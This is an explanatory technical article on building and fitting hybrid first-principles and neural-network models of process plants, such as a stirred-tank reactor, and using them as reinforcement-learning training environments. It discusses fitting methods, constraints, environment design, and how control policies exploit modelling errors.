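# Hybrid first-principles and data-driven plant models as training environments for reinforcement learning

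## What is a hybrid plant model, and why would a controller be trained in one?

A hybrid plant model is a mathematical model of an industrial plant that combines physical equations with components learned from data. The equations express what engineers already know, such as that a substance flowing into a vessel must flow out, react or build up inside. The learned components, usually neural networks, represent relationships that nobody has managed to write as equations, such as how fast a reaction runs over a particular catalyst. *From Hybrid Mechanistic—Data-Driven Modeling Toward Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Samadi and Schuppert, 2026) gives a bioreactor as the standard case, in which the material balances stay fixed as equations and only the cells' growth rate comes from data. The idea dates from the early 1990s, according to *A review and perspective on hybrid modeling methodologies* (Schweidtmann,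 Zhang and von Stosch, 2024). Control engineers often call such a model a grey box, because it sits between a "white box" model built purely from theory and a "black box" model built purely from data.

One use of a hybrid model is to train a controller that learns by trial and error. The controller needs a model to practice on, and the kind of model matters, because of how plants run and how such controllers learn.

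### The plant

A process plant turns material and energy into products by passing them through reactors, separators, heat exchangers and pumps. Some plants work in batches, filling, reacting, emptying and starting again, while continuous plants run without stopping to load. The controller of a continuous plant has to hold it at a chosen steady condition or steer it along a planned path from one condition to another, a task described in *Machine Learning for Process Control of (Bio)Chemical Processes* (Himmel, Matschek and colleagues, 2023).

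A stirred-tank reactor is a simple example of a plant. Liquid containing a substance A flows into a tank, A turns into a product B, and the mixture flows out. A stirrer keeps the contents uniform, so one concentration and one temperature describe the whole tank. The reaction gives off heat, which cooling water in a coil carries away. *PC-Gym* (Bloor, Torraca and colleagues, 2024), an open-source set of simulated plants for testing learning controllers, includes a reactor of this kind.

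The state of the plant is the set of quantities that describe its condition at a given moment, here the concentration of A and the temperature. Some of these are hard to measure on a real plant. Operators may send a sample to the laboratory only once a shift or once a day, so a controller often works with an estimate. The control inputs are the quantities the controller can set. The *PC-Gym* reactor has one, the temperature of the cooling water, which can be set between 295 and 302 kelvin. The operating constraints are the limits the plant must stay within, such as a maximum temperature, the lowest purity the customer will accept, a cap on emissions, or the range of a valve.

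Even this small system is awkward to control. The reaction runs faster in a warmer tank and releases more heat, which warms the tank further. The same amount of cooling can also allow more than one steady state, some of them undesirable.

### The controller that learns

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods in which a controller improves by acting and observing the results. At each time step, the controller reads the plant's state and picks an action, which is a setting of the control inputs. It then receives a reward, a number that scores the result. The policy is the rule that turns states into actions, and in current work it is usually a neural network. In the *PC-Gym* reactor, each step lasts 25 seconds and the reward is minus the squared distance between the plant's state and its target, so the highest possible reward is zero.

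An episode is one complete run. For this reactor it takes 60 steps, or 25 minutes, and the target concentration changes twice along the way. Then the simulation resets and the next episode begins. The learning algorithm looks for the policy with the highest expected value of

J = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + … + γᵀ⁻¹r_T,

where r₁ is the reward after the first step, T is the number of steps and γ, the discount factor, is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. With γ = 0.99, the last reward of a 60-step episode weighs about 55% as much as the first. Because the sum runs over the whole episode, a policy can accept a poor step now for better ones later, such as cooling early to head off a temperature rise. (Process engineers often write the same problem with a cost to minimise, as Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning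 Methods in Process Systems Engineering*, do. Only the sign changes.)

In its basic form, reinforcement learning requires no knowledge of chemistry, which is a large part of its appeal. The algorithm tries actions, partly at random, and shifts the policy towards those that led to higher total reward. This takes a very large number of trials.

### Why not practise on the plant?

In the *PC-Gym* experiments, Bloor and colleagues trained each of their three algorithms for 50,000 steps, a modest number in simulation. On a real reactor, at 25 seconds a step, the same training would take more than 14 days of uninterrupted experimenting. On a real extraction column like theirs, which moves a dissolved substance between a liquid and a gas, it would take over five and a half years at one step an hour. Each training run produces a single policy, for one reward function and one choice of algorithm settings,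 and engineers rarely get those right the first time. *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) likewise notes that repeating a trial tens of thousands of times on a physical system can be prohibitively costly.

The other obstacle is that training on the plant is dangerous, because an untrained policy acts more or less at random. A bad choice of cooling is harmless in a simulator, but on the plant it can ruin product, damage equipment or hurt someone. Standard algorithms do not guarantee that a policy will respect the operating constraints, either during or after training. Experiments also cost money even when nothing goes wrong. Himmel and colleagues note that they often mean stopping production, which makers of bulk chemicals may be unable to afford because their margins are thin.

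In their 2024 survey, *Machine learning for industrial sensing and control*, Lawrence, Damarla and colleagues found few tests of reinforcement learning on physical equipment. Most of those tuned simple feedback controllers or ran small rigs of connected tanks. The team judged that algorithms that learn without a model still needed too much data for industrial use. A 2025 survey by Bloor and colleagues describes a learned controller that regulates acidity in open photobioreactors, where algae grow. Its developers fine-tuned it every day on the real system, but it had first learned offline from the recorded behaviour of a conventional controller.

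So engineers usually train the policy on a model of the plant instead. The model takes the current state and an action and returns the next state, so the policy can learn by trial and error in simulation, as fast as the computer can run the model.

A good plant model can also be used for control without reinforcement learning. Model predictive control, already well established in the process industries, uses the model at every step to compute the best sequence of actions over a stretch of the future, applies the first, and repeats. It also handles constraints more naturally than reinforcement learning does. On the *PC-Gym* reactor, a predictive controller with a perfect model outscored all three learned policies. The reason to train a policy instead is computing time. Lawrence and colleagues point out that a trained policy needs almost none on the plant, whereas an optimisation that properly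 accounts for uncertainty can grow too large to solve between one decision and the next.

Either way, the model has to be accurate. *PC-Gym* trained and tested its policies in the same simulator, so their scores don't measure how well they perform when the plant differs from the model, as a real plant always does to some extent.

### Theory, data, or both

Four pieces of theory come up again and again in plant models.

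A mass balance tracks the amount of A in the tank, which changes by what flows in, minus what flows out, minus what reacts. An energy balance does the same for heat, counting what the feed brings, what the reaction releases and what the cooling water removes. Reaction kinetics describe how fast a reaction goes. In the *PC-Gym* reactor the rate is k·C·e^(−E/RT), where C is the concentration of A, T the absolute temperature, R the gas constant, and k and E are constants specific to the reaction. The exponential makes the rate climb steeply with temperature. Thermodynamic equilibrium is the condition at which a system left alone would stop changing, for example the proportions in which a substance finally divides between a liquid and a gas. It doesn't determine how quickly the system gets there.

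These pieces are not equally secure. The balances hold in every reactor ever built. A rate law belongs to one reaction on one catalyst, and somebody has to establish it by experiment. Dake, Bindlish and Rawlings (2026), in *A tale of perfect fit and phantom optima*, remark that in industrial practice the kinetics are almost never known from first principles. That is why so many hybrid models divide the work at this point, with equations for the balances and a neural network for the rate. For the stirred-tank reactor, the options look like this:

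| | Mechanistic model | Hybrid model | Data-driven model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mass and energy balances | Equations | Equations | None; any balance has to emerge from the data |
| Reaction rate | Rate law with a few fitted constants | Neural network fitted to data | No separate rate; one network maps state and action to the next state |
| Main demand on the engineer | Full understanding of the process | Partial understanding, plus data that reveal the rate | Plentiful data that cover all operating conditions |
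| Main weakness | Wrong or missing mechanisms | Errors in the learned rate or in the assumed physics | No physical limits on its predictions |

A mechanistic model has few free constants, so a fairly small number of measurements can fix them, and it tends to stay accurate beyond the conditions of those measurements. But it takes a lot of work to build and keep current, and its accuracy depends on its assumptions. Dake and colleagues explain that if the assumed kinetics have the wrong form, there may be no choice of constants for which the model's most profitable operating point matches the plant's.

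A data-driven model is quick to build and requires little process knowledge, but it needs more data than a first-principles model, does not conserve mass or energy, and can quickly lose accuracy away from its training data.

Hybrid models are meant to combine the strengths of first-principles and data-driven models. Mukherjee and Zavala (2025), in *Physics-Constrained Machine Learning for Chemical Engineering*, give an example using noisy measurements from a reactor. A small neural network on its own missed the trends in the concentrations, while the same kind of network with physical constraints built in followed them more closely and with narrower uncertainty bands. This example shows that physics can help when data are poor, but with one reactor and a deliberately small network, it gives little indication of how large the benefit usually is. However, Schweidtmann and colleagues warn that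 an error in the assumed equations biases the whole hybrid model and limits how well it can ever perform.

### Inside and outside the records

A model interpolates when it predicts at conditions surrounded by the data it was fitted to, and extrapolates when it predicts at conditions outside that data. If a reactor's records cover temperatures from 320 to 335 kelvin, a prediction at 328 kelvin is interpolation and one at 345 kelvin is extrapolation. Predicting for a high temperature and a low concentration together is also extrapolation if the records contain each separately but never both at once.

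Theory can extend a model's reach in some directions and not in others, as a small example from Schweidtmann and colleagues makes clear. An output y depends on three inputs. If nothing is known about the relationship, and each input needs testing at a high and a low value, a data-driven model needs 2³ = 8 experiments. Now suppose theory supplies the effect of the third input, so that

y = x₃/(x₃ + p) · f(x₁, x₂),

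with p a constant and f the learned component. Four experiments are enough. The model can also predict for values of x₃ that nobody has tested, as long as the mechanism behind the formula still governs the system. For x₁ and x₂ it gains no such freedom, because f is still just a curve through data.

Plant records tend to cover a narrow range of conditions because the existing controllers hold the plant steady. *The Milieu, Science & Logic of Feedback Control* (2025) describes a sugar mill where data gathered under the original controllers were poorly suited to fitting the model that a better controller needed. Collecting more informative data would have meant disturbing the plant on purpose, which would have made control somewhat worse. According to *Iterative Model-Learning Scheme via Gaussian Processes for Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026), such strong test signals often can't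 be used on industrial systems, so the measurements cover the possible conditions only sparsely. Old records may also no longer describe the plant, since equipment fouls and ages and engineers modify it.

A policy trained to maximise reward will try actions outside the historical operating records. To some extent it should, because a policy that only repeated what the operators did would not improve on them. But maximising reward does not by itself keep the policy close to the data. Offline reinforcement learning, which learns directly from historical records without a plant model, has the same problem. *HOFLON* (2025) identifies its central challenge as estimating the value of state-action combinations that the records never contained. *Uncertainty-Aware Hybrid Offline Reinforcement Learning with Online Action Selection* (2026) notes that maximising an estimate fitted to such records can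 favour exactly the combinations they represent poorly. A similar problem arises with a learned plant model. It predicts a next state for any action the policy tries, whether or not data support the prediction, and where the prediction is wrongly favourable, training rewards the policy for that action. In this failure, called model exploitation, the policy gains reward from the model's errors while performing worse on the plant.

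Whether hybrid models are worth using as training environments therefore depends on the answers to three questions. The first is whether the built-in equations make predictions more reliable outside the range of the data, and if so, how far and in which directions.

Another question is whether hybrid models leave a policy fewer errors to exploit. A mass balance can stop a model from creating matter, but a model with a wrong reaction rate can satisfy every balance and still give misleading predictions. Dake and colleagues fitted hybrid models and a data-driven model to a simulated vinyl acetate plant. Both kinds reproduced the measurements accurately but put the most profitable operating point in the wrong place. The error lost close to 30% of the profit with the worst hybrid model and more than half with the data-driven model. The study used a conventional optimiser rather than reinforcement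 learning, but a policy trained to maximise reward could exploit similar errors.

To build a hybrid model, someone has to write the equations, decide which of them to trust, and fit a neural network inside them. The computer then has to solve the combined model at each of those tens of thousands of training steps.

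## How is a hybrid plant model built and fitted?

The stirred tank from the previous section is small enough to show how an engineer builds and fits a hybrid model, and it is the reactor example from here on.

### The reactor example

The mixture leaves the tank as fast as the feed enters, so the volume stays constant. Two balances describe the tank as A turns into B:

dC/dt = (F/V)(C_f − C) − r

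dT/dt = (F/V)(T_f − T) + J·r − cooling

C is the concentration of A in the tank, T is the temperature and t is time. F is the volume of liquid flowing through per minute and V is the volume in the tank, so F/V is the fraction of the contents that the flow replaces each minute. C_f and T_f are the concentration and temperature of the feed. The reaction rate r is the amount of A that reacts per minute in each unit of volume, and J is the temperature rise per unit of A reacted. The cooling term is the rate at which the cooling water lowers the temperature, which in this example is κ(T − T_c). The policy sets the water temperature T_c, and κ is a heat-transfer constant. The example assumes that the engineer knows everything except r, and that r depends only on C and T.

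*Dynamic Hybrid Modeling* (Caspari, Bierweiler and colleagues, 2025) uses a standard version of this reactor. With its constants, J is about 0.21 kelvin per mole per cubic metre, so a feed of 1,000 moles per cubic metre would warm by about 209 kelvin if all of it reacted. The rate more than doubles between 325 and 335 kelvin. An error in r therefore causes an error in temperature, which feeds back into r.

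### Where the network goes

In the serial structure, a neural network takes the place of r in both balances:

dC/dt = (F/V)(C_f − C) − r_θ(C, T)

dT/dt = (F/V)(T_f − T) + J·r_θ(C, T) − cooling

The network receives C and T and returns one number, the rate. The symbol θ stands for its weights, the numbers that fitting adjusts. Because the same r_θ appears in both lines, multiplying the first by J and adding the second makes it cancel:

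d(T + J·C)/dt = (F/V)[(T_f + J·C_f) − (T + J·C)] − cooling.

So however wrong the learned rate is, the model always releases exactly as much heat as the A it consumes should give off.

*CSTR Reactor*, a worked example in the documentation of the open-source control toolbox HILO-MPC, builds almost the same model for a reversible reaction. Its network has ten hidden neurons and is trained on rates calculated with the true rate law on a regular grid of conditions. A predictive controller using this hybrid model reached practically the same conversion of A as one using the true equations (50.87% against 50.88%), though it used about 4% more heat. In a real plant, no instrument measures r directly, so no such grid of rates is available, and most of the difficulty in fitting comes from this.

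The parallel structure starts from a complete mechanistic model. The engineer assumes a rate law, perhaps k·C·e^(−E/RT) with rough constants, and solves the balances over one time step. A network then corrects the result:

(C, T)_next = M(C, T, T_c) + e_θ(C, T, T_c),

where M is the mechanistic prediction and e_θ the learned correction. The network receives the state and the action and returns two numbers, one to add to the concentration and one to add to the temperature. Schweidtmann and colleagues reserve the term for models whose mechanistic part could describe the plant on its own, with the network only improving its accuracy. An example in Sharma and Liu (2021), in *A Hybrid Science-Guided Machine Learning Approach for Modeling Chemical Processes*, is a batch polymerisation reactor. Its simplified model left out the gel effect, a speeding-up of the reaction as the mixture thickens, and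 three networks supplied the missing corrections to the conversion and to two measures of chain length. In the reactor example, nothing ties the two corrections together. The network can remove some A without adding the matching heat.

A purely data-driven one-step predictor drops the balances:

(C, T)_next = N_θ(C, T, T_c).

Here the network takes the same three numbers and returns the next state directly. If the measurements come at irregular intervals, the length of the interval can be another input, as in the data-driven model that *Hybrid Neural Ordinary Differential Equations for Data-Efficient Polymerization Modeling with Incomplete Kinetics* (Almanasreh, Mitsos and Cramer, 2026) uses for comparison. The paper also tests a neural ordinary differential equation, in which a network returns dC/dt and dT/dt and a solver integrates them. That model runs in continuous time, like the serial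 hybrid, but still contains no physics.

| Model of the reactor | Network receives | Network returns | Remaining physics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serial hybrid | C, T | Rate r | Both balances |
| Parallel hybrid | C, T, T_c | Corrections to the next C and T | Both balances and an assumed rate law, before correction |
| One-step predictor | C, T, T_c | Next C and T | None |

(Johansen and Foss (1995), in *Operating Regime Based Process Modeling and Identification*, trace the serial arrangement to Psichogios and Ungar in 1992 and the parallel one to Thompson and Kramer in 1994.)

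Real models often fall between these types. In their version of the reactor, Caspari and colleagues keep only the flow terms and use one network for the rest of the concentration balance and another for the rest of the temperature balance. The engineer then doesn't need to know J or κ, but the cancellation above is lost because the two networks can imply different amounts of reacted A.

### Estimating the rate from derivatives

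The most direct way to fit the serial model is to turn the mass balance around:

r = (F/V)(C_f − C) − dC/dt.

The engineer estimates dC/dt from successive measurements, as (C_next − C)/Δt, and computes r for each estimate. Any standard software can then fit a network to the resulting table of concentrations, temperatures and rates. The main advantage, according to *Comparison of neural closure models for discretised PDEs* (2022), is that computing the gradient requires differentiating only the network, not an equation solver. The drawback is that the data must include time derivatives. That paper concerns simulated physical fields rather than plants, and its derivatives came from a high-resolution simulation, whereas a plant's must be estimated from measurements.

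Differencing amplifies noise badly. Suppose C is 500 moles per cubic metre and each measurement has a random error of 2%, or 10 moles per cubic metre. With one measurement a minute, the estimated derivative has an error of √2 × 10 / 1, or about 14 moles per cubic metre per minute. With the constants from Caspari and colleagues, the true rate at 325 kelvin is about 73 in the same units, so the error is about a fifth of the rate. Measuring every six seconds makes the error ten times larger, or nearly twice the rate. Measuring less often reduces the error from noise, but the difference then averages over real changes in the rate.

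Smoothing the data before fitting helps up to a point. *Fitting micro-kinetic models to transient kinetics of temporal analysis of product reactors* (2024) compared two ways of fitting reaction constants as noise increased. The conventional method takes derivatives at the data points, and at high noise its results deviated from the true concentrations even after a standard smoothing filter was applied. The other method, which used a neural network to interpolate the concentrations while fitting the constants, was more robust to noise.

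Unmeasured states are a more basic obstacle, because their derivatives can't be estimated by differencing measurements. In the reactor example, if only temperature is measured, the energy balance still gives r from dT/dt, and the mass balance then gives C, provided the starting concentration is known. But any error in J or in the cooling term then causes an error in the learned rate. If too many states are unmeasured, none of the balance equations can be solved for r.

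### Fitting whole trajectories

Trajectory fitting never differentiates the data. Instead, it repeats these steps:

1. Start the hybrid model from the initial state of a recorded run and apply the recorded control inputs.
2. Let a numerical solver integrate the balances, calling the network for r as it goes.
3. Compare predictions with measurements at the times when measurements exist, and average the squared differences.
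4. Work out how that average changes with each weight, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

In symbols, the method minimises

L(θ) = (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ŷ_θ(tᵢ) − yᵢ‖²,

where yᵢ is the measurement at time tᵢ, ŷ_θ(tᵢ) is the model's prediction for it and N is the number of measurements. Most versions add a small penalty on large weights.

The last step is harder than it looks, because a weight affects the concentration now and, through it, every later rate. Let s be the change in C per unit change in one weight. At constant temperature,

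ds/dt = −(F/V + ∂r/∂C)·s − ∂r/∂θ.

The last term is the weight's immediate effect on the rate, and the other term carries forward the effect the weight has already had. Solving one such equation per weight is slow for a large network. *Integral chemical reaction neural networks* (2026) describes the two usual alternatives. One propagates gradients back through every solver operation. The other, the adjoint method, integrates a companion equation backwards in time. Both require a full solution of the differential equations on every pass.

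In return, trajectory fitting is much less sensitive to noise. One bad measurement can cause a large error in an estimated derivative, but it has limited influence on a curve that must also pass near the neighbouring measurements. The method can also handle unmeasured states, as long as they affect something the plant does measure. Almanasreh and colleagues fit a polymerisation model to simulated measurements of conversion alone. Their network outputs the total concentration of radicals, the short-lived reactive molecules that consume the raw material. Training works even though the data don't include this concentration, because the radicals determine how fast the conversion rises.

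But such traces can be ambiguous. In the reactor example, a tank with a lot of A and a slow reaction can warm exactly as fast as one with little A and a fast reaction. If only temperature data are available, the fit may give the wrong combination of concentration and reaction speed, especially when the starting concentration is also unknown. Schweidtmann and colleagues also warn that a dynamic hybrid model can match the measured states adequately and still get their derivatives completely wrong.

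Trajectory fitting can also fail at the start, because a network with random initial weights may return rates so extreme that the solver breaks down. This is most likely in stiff systems, where some processes run far faster than others. *Evaluation of optimisation and Bayesian inference methods for reaction rates* (2026), a study of atmospheric chemistry, avoids this by fitting in three stages. A black-box model first fits a smooth curve through the concentration data. Matching the derivatives of that curve then gives rough values for the rate coefficients. Finally, trajectory fitting refines these values against the original data, because the smooth curve loses the fastest changes.

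In *A Simultaneous Approach for Training Neural Differential-Algebraic Systems of Equations*, Lueg, Alves and colleagues (2025) avoid repeated calls to a solver. They divide each run into short intervals, approximate the states on each by polynomials, and find the states and network weights together in one large optimisation, with the balances as constraints. Here too, a good starting point matters, so they first leave the network out and let the unknown term vary freely over time, with a penalty on abrupt changes, and then train the network to reproduce the result. In a test on four connected tanks of liquid, the quickest version of the optimisation failed on one of three problems without this preparation and solved all three with it. But the preparation biases the answers towards smooth ones, and the average squared error in the learned terms rose from about 0.07 to between 0.08 and 0.09.

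### Incremental identification

That preparatory step is almost a complete fitting method by itself. Incremental identification treats estimating the rate at each moment and finding what the rate depends on as separate problems. Caspari and colleagues divide it into four steps.

**Estimate the rate over time.** The engineer replaces r by an unknown value for each short interval, r₁, r₂, r₃ and so on, with no network involved. An optimiser chooses the values that minimise

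Σⱼ wⱼ(ŷⱼ − yⱼ)² + λ Σₖ (rₖ₊₁ − rₖ)²,

subject to the balances. The first sum measures the misfit to the data, with a weight wⱼ for each measurement, and the second penalises jumps in the rate.

**Choosing the inputs.** Each estimated rate is now paired with the states and control inputs at the same time. Caspari and colleagues use a variable as a network input if its correlation with the rate exceeds a threshold. This is quick, but ordinary correlation detects only roughly straight-line relationships. It would miss the effect of temperature on a rate that peaks in the middle of the temperature range.

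Training the network to predict the rate from the chosen inputs is ordinary regression, so standard machine-learning software can do it without using the balances.

The engineer puts the network into the balances, runs the finished model on the original experiments, and checks it against the measurements again.

The main advantage of fitting in two steps is that faults are easier to find. If no sequence of rates can reproduce the data in the first step, the balances or the smoothness weight must be wrong, because that step doesn't use the network. If the rates look sensible but the network can't reproduce them, the problem is in the network or its inputs. With trajectory fitting, both kinds of fault produce the same poor fit, so they are hard to tell apart.

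Caspari and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated reactor experiments of 2.5 hours each, with 2% noise added. They also added an unnecessary unknown term to the liquid-level balance. Its estimates averaged almost zero and correlated with nothing, so they removed the term. Networks with two hidden layers of four neurons were enough for the concentration and temperature terms.

The smoothness penalty protects the method from noise and gaps in the data. When the team kept only a few of the measurements, fits with and without the penalty both passed close to them, but without it the estimated terms swung erratically between measurements and were far from their true values. Setting λ takes judgement, because too large a value would also flatten real jumps, such as those after a sudden change in the cooling. The team started near zero and raised λ until the swings disappeared.

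It is less clear how far incremental identification can tolerate unmeasured states. Schweidtmann and colleagues write that it and a closely related two-step method need measurements of all the outputs. Yet Caspari and colleagues also applied their method to a simulated bioreactor with 30 differential equations, using only four quantities sampled once a day. The mechanistic equations supplied the other states, and the networks for cell growth and death used only the four measured quantities as inputs. The resulting model accurately predicted a run whose starting conditions lay between those of the training runs. This suggests that the requirement can be relaxed when the rest of the model is reliable. The test was favourable, though, because the equations outside the two learned rates were exactly those that had generated the data.

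Fitting the rate separately has another weakness. The network learns to match r at each moment, while a simulation accumulates whatever errors remain. In the reactor test, the learned terms stayed close to the true ones but the predicted concentration and temperature diverged more noticeably. A simple calculation shows how this happens. If the learned rate is too high by a constant amount δ, and temperature plays no part, the concentration error e obeys

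de/dt = −(F/V)·e − δ.

In a continuous tank, fresh feed gradually washes the error out, so it levels off at −δV/F. In a batch tank, F is zero, so the error grows throughout the run. Trajectory fitting measures this accumulated error directly, which is a good reason to use it for a final round of adjustment if the model is small enough.

### Implicit models

In the reactor example, the solver can calculate every term directly from C and T. Many plant models also contain quantities that the solver has to find by solving an equation. Suppose some of the A evaporates into the space above the liquid, quickly enough that the two phases are always in equilibrium. Let n be the total amount of A, y the amount in the liquid, and K_θ(y) the ratio of vapour to liquid, which a network supplies. Then y must satisfy

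h(y) = y + K_θ(y)·y − n = 0.

Because K itself depends on y, the solver has to find y by trial and improvement, and it has to do so again at every step of the simulation. A hybrid model with equations like this is an implicit hybrid model. Lueg and colleagues write the general form as

dx/dt = f(x, y, z), 0 = h(x, y, z), z = network(x, y; θ),

where x contains the states that change over time, y the quantities that the algebraic equations determine, and z the learned terms.

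Fitting needs the effect of each weight on y, even though there is no formula for y. Fortunately, the software does not have to trace its way back through the search. A small change in a weight shifts y by just enough to keep h at zero, so the two effects on h must cancel:

(∂h/∂y)·(dy/dθ) + ∂h/∂θ = 0, which gives dy/dθ = −(∂h/∂θ)/(∂h/∂y).

This result is the implicit function theorem. For the evaporating reactor, it gives

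dy/dθ = −y·(∂K/∂θ) / (1 + K + y·∂K/∂y).

With several unknowns, the division becomes a system of linear equations, which the software solves after the search finishes. In *A novel implicit hybrid machine learning model*, Machalek and colleagues used automatic differentiation and iterative solving to fit an implicit hybrid model of a stirred-tank reactor, then trained a policy in the fitted model.

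The method breaks down when ∂h/∂y is zero, and gradients become very large as it approaches zero. Models where ∂h/∂y is never zero are called index-1, and most control applications use them. The four-tank system that Lueg and colleagues studied is not index-1. Two of its tanks must always have equal levels, and the equation for this condition doesn't contain the flows it is supposed to determine. The modeler has to either differentiate the equation with respect to time until the flows appear or use a method that handles the original form, as Lueg and colleagues' method does.

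Phase equilibrium adds another difficulty because its equations can have several solutions. A mixture settles in the state of lowest free energy, but a solver can stop at a higher local minimum. *Differentiable Thermodynamic Phase-Equilibria for Machine Learning* (2026) notes that this gives the wrong equilibrium and wrong, erratic gradients that can destabilise training. For two-component mixtures, its method checks a grid of candidate compositions and picks the best. Picking from a list has no useful gradient, so the method computes gradients from a smooth weighted average of the candidates instead.

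### Hard and soft constraints

There are two ways to make a model respect a physical rule. A soft constraint adds a penalty for breaking the rule to the quantity that fitting minimises. For a balance of the form G·x + D·y = b, where x contains the model's inputs, y its outputs, and G, D and b are known constants, the fitting problem becomes

minimise (1/N) Σᵢ ‖ŷᵢ − yᵢ‖² + λ·(1/N) Σᵢ ‖G·xᵢ + D·ŷᵢ − b‖².

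The weight λ sets how much the rule counts relative to the data. The fitted model can still break the rule, because fitting balances violations of the rule against errors on the data and applies the penalty only at the points used in the fit.

A hard constraint makes the rule impossible to break. Chen, Constante Flores and Li (2024), in *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Linear Equality Constraints*, do this by passing the network's raw prediction ŷ through a fixed final layer:

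ỹ = ŷ − Dᵀ(DDᵀ)⁻¹(G·x + D·ŷ − b).

The bracket on the right is the amount by which the prediction misses the balance. The formula removes this error by moving the prediction to the nearest point that satisfies the balance exactly. Suppose 10 kilograms a minute enter a separator and the network predicts outflows of 6 and 5. The total is 1 too high, so the layer subtracts 0.5 from each and returns 5.5 and 4.5. The mass now balances, but the split between the outflows may still be wrong. The correction can also make a flow negative. For example, it turns raw predictions of 0.2 and 10.8 into −0.3 and 10.3.

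Penalties can leave substantial violations. *Physics-Informed Neural Networks with Hard Nonlinear Equality and Inequality Constraints* (2025) compared penalties with hard constraints on a simulated distillation process with six mass and energy balances. The network with penalties did not reduce the violations enough, even with a penalty weight of 10. The comparison used only one weight and one process, and a larger weight might have reduced the violations further, though it would probably have made the predictions less accurate. Some of these balances multiply one unknown by another, so the simple formula above doesn't apply, and the network with hard constraints has to solve a set of equations for each prediction.

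The serial structure also provides hard constraints through the form of its equations. The balances in the reactor example hold for any network, but they do not stop the concentration of A from going negative, which can happen if the network returns a large rate when no A is left. Lueg and colleagues show this in a simulated bioreactor. They fitted a hybrid model to only two runs, and from one of two new starting points, ordinary integration drove the concentration of the cells' food below zero. They fixed this by solving for the whole run as an optimisation problem that can adjust the network's output wherever a limit would otherwise be broken.

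For the reactor example, a cheaper solution is to write the rate as

r = C·g_θ(C, T),

with a final layer that keeps g_θ positive. The rate is then zero when C is zero, and the feed can only push the concentration up. This makes non-negative concentration a hard constraint, at least for an exact solution of the equations; a solver that takes very large steps could still overshoot. Almanasreh and colleagues get a similar guarantee by choosing a different variable. Their model tracks the logarithm of the remaining raw material, so the amount itself can never be negative. They add soft penalties to discourage the conversion from decreasing or leaving the range from 0 to 1.

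### From fitted model to training environment

The fitted model gives rates of change, but a reinforcement-learning algorithm needs an environment that accepts an action and returns the next state and a reward. Turning the model into such an environment takes a few more decisions, most of which appear as settings in *PC-Gym*, the set of simulated plants by Bloor and colleagues.

The first choice is the time step, the period (say, 25 seconds) for which the environment holds the action constant while the solver integrates the balances. The environment then returns the new C and T. A serial hybrid can run at any step length because its equations are in continuous time. A one-step predictor, or the correction in a parallel hybrid, works only at the time interval used in its training data unless the interval is one of its inputs.

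Next come the action limits. A policy network can output any number, but the cooling water has a limited range. The environment can clip the output at the nearest limit or squeeze it smoothly into range. For water between 295 and 302 kelvin, the smooth version is

T_c = 298.5 + 3.5·tanh(a),

where a is the network's raw output. These are the limits of the equipment. The data used to fit the model may cover only part of that range.

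The environment also needs disturbances, or the policy will learn to control a plant where nothing unexpected happens. In the reactor example, the feed concentration C_f and feed temperature T_f can vary at random during an episode. *PC-Gym* writes the next state as a function of the current state, the action and a disturbance, and draws the initial state from a probability distribution so that training doesn't always begin at the same point. Engineers can also draw uncertain constants such as κ from a distribution, with a new value for each episode.

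Besides rewarding the policy for staying near the target, the designer can penalize energy use or large changes in the action. Operating constraints limit what the plant may do, unlike the hard and soft constraints above, which limit what the model may predict. The designer can subtract a penalty from the reward when the policy breaks an operating constraint, or can require the probability of staying within each limit to be at least a chosen value, as one formulation in *PC-Gym* does. In both cases, the environment checks the limits against the predicted state. If the model underestimates the temperature, for example, the policy can break the real limit without losing any reward.

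Finally, the designer has to decide when an episode ends. *PC-Gym* uses a fixed number of steps. This number matters more for a learned model than for an exact one because the learned model's errors accumulate over the episode. When a controller runs on the plant, new measurements can correct the model's state, which Caspari and colleagues consider essential for long periods of use. This correction isn't available during training because the model runs without the plant.

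An environment may also need to end an episode early, for instance if the temperature passes a safety limit or the solver fails. With the squared-distance reward of the *PC-Gym* reactor, every step earns zero or less, so ending the episode avoids any further negative rewards. A policy that has lost control of the reactor could then score better by triggering the safety stop than by regaining control, unless the designer penalizes early stopping heavily enough.

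## Why do policies exploit errors in the model they are trained in?

Training selects policies by predicted reward alone, so a favourable modelling error counts for as much as a good control move.

### Selection favours overestimates

Suppose an engineer uses a fitted model to compare several cooling strategies for the reactor example, and its reward predictions are as likely to be too high as too low. The strategy with the highest predicted reward will still tend to earn less on the plant than predicted, because a strategy is more likely to rank first if its reward is overestimated. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) introduced this effect to decision analysis. In its illustration, quoted in the reference entry *Optimizer's curse*, three options are all worth zero, and each estimate has a random error with a standard deviation of 1. On average, the option with the highest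 estimate appears to be worth 0.85. With 100 options the figure would be about 2.5, and with 1,000 about 3.2.

A training run considers far more than 1,000 alternatives, since every change to the policy network's weights gives a new policy. These figures don't apply directly because similar policies have similar errors, but the bias is in the same direction.

A model's accuracy on average does little to stop a policy from exploiting its errors. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) simulated the assignment of refugees to cities so that no assignment could beat a random one. They fitted a model to past outcomes, chose the assignments with the best predictions, and used the same model to estimate the gain in employment. The estimated gain was around 60%, although the true gain was zero.

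They also showed that evaluating the decisions with a second model, fitted to separate data, doesn't reliably solve the problem. For plants, an obvious precaution is to train a policy in a model fitted to half the records and test it in one fitted to the other half. This test can reveal errors due to noise, which differs between the halves, but not errors that both models share. One source of shared error is regularisation, which favours simple models to prevent overfitting, for example by penalising large weights. Its effect can be tiny where data are plentiful but large where they are sparse.

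In the reactor example, a network with no data above 335 kelvin may predict that the reaction rate levels off above that temperature. The reactor then appears productive and easy to cool at 345 kelvin in the model, but in the real plant the rate keeps climbing and raises the temperature further.

Sometimes a model fits its records well but misses the relationship a controller depends on. *Physics-informed Modularized Neural Network for Advanced Building Control by Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a purely data-driven network that predicted indoor temperatures in line with the measurements. But when the heating and cooling power varied from 4 kilowatts to −4 kilowatts, the predicted temperature did not change. A policy trained in this model to save energy would learn to switch the equipment off. More training data, normally the first remedy to try, made the network's response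 to heating and cooling less physically realistic.

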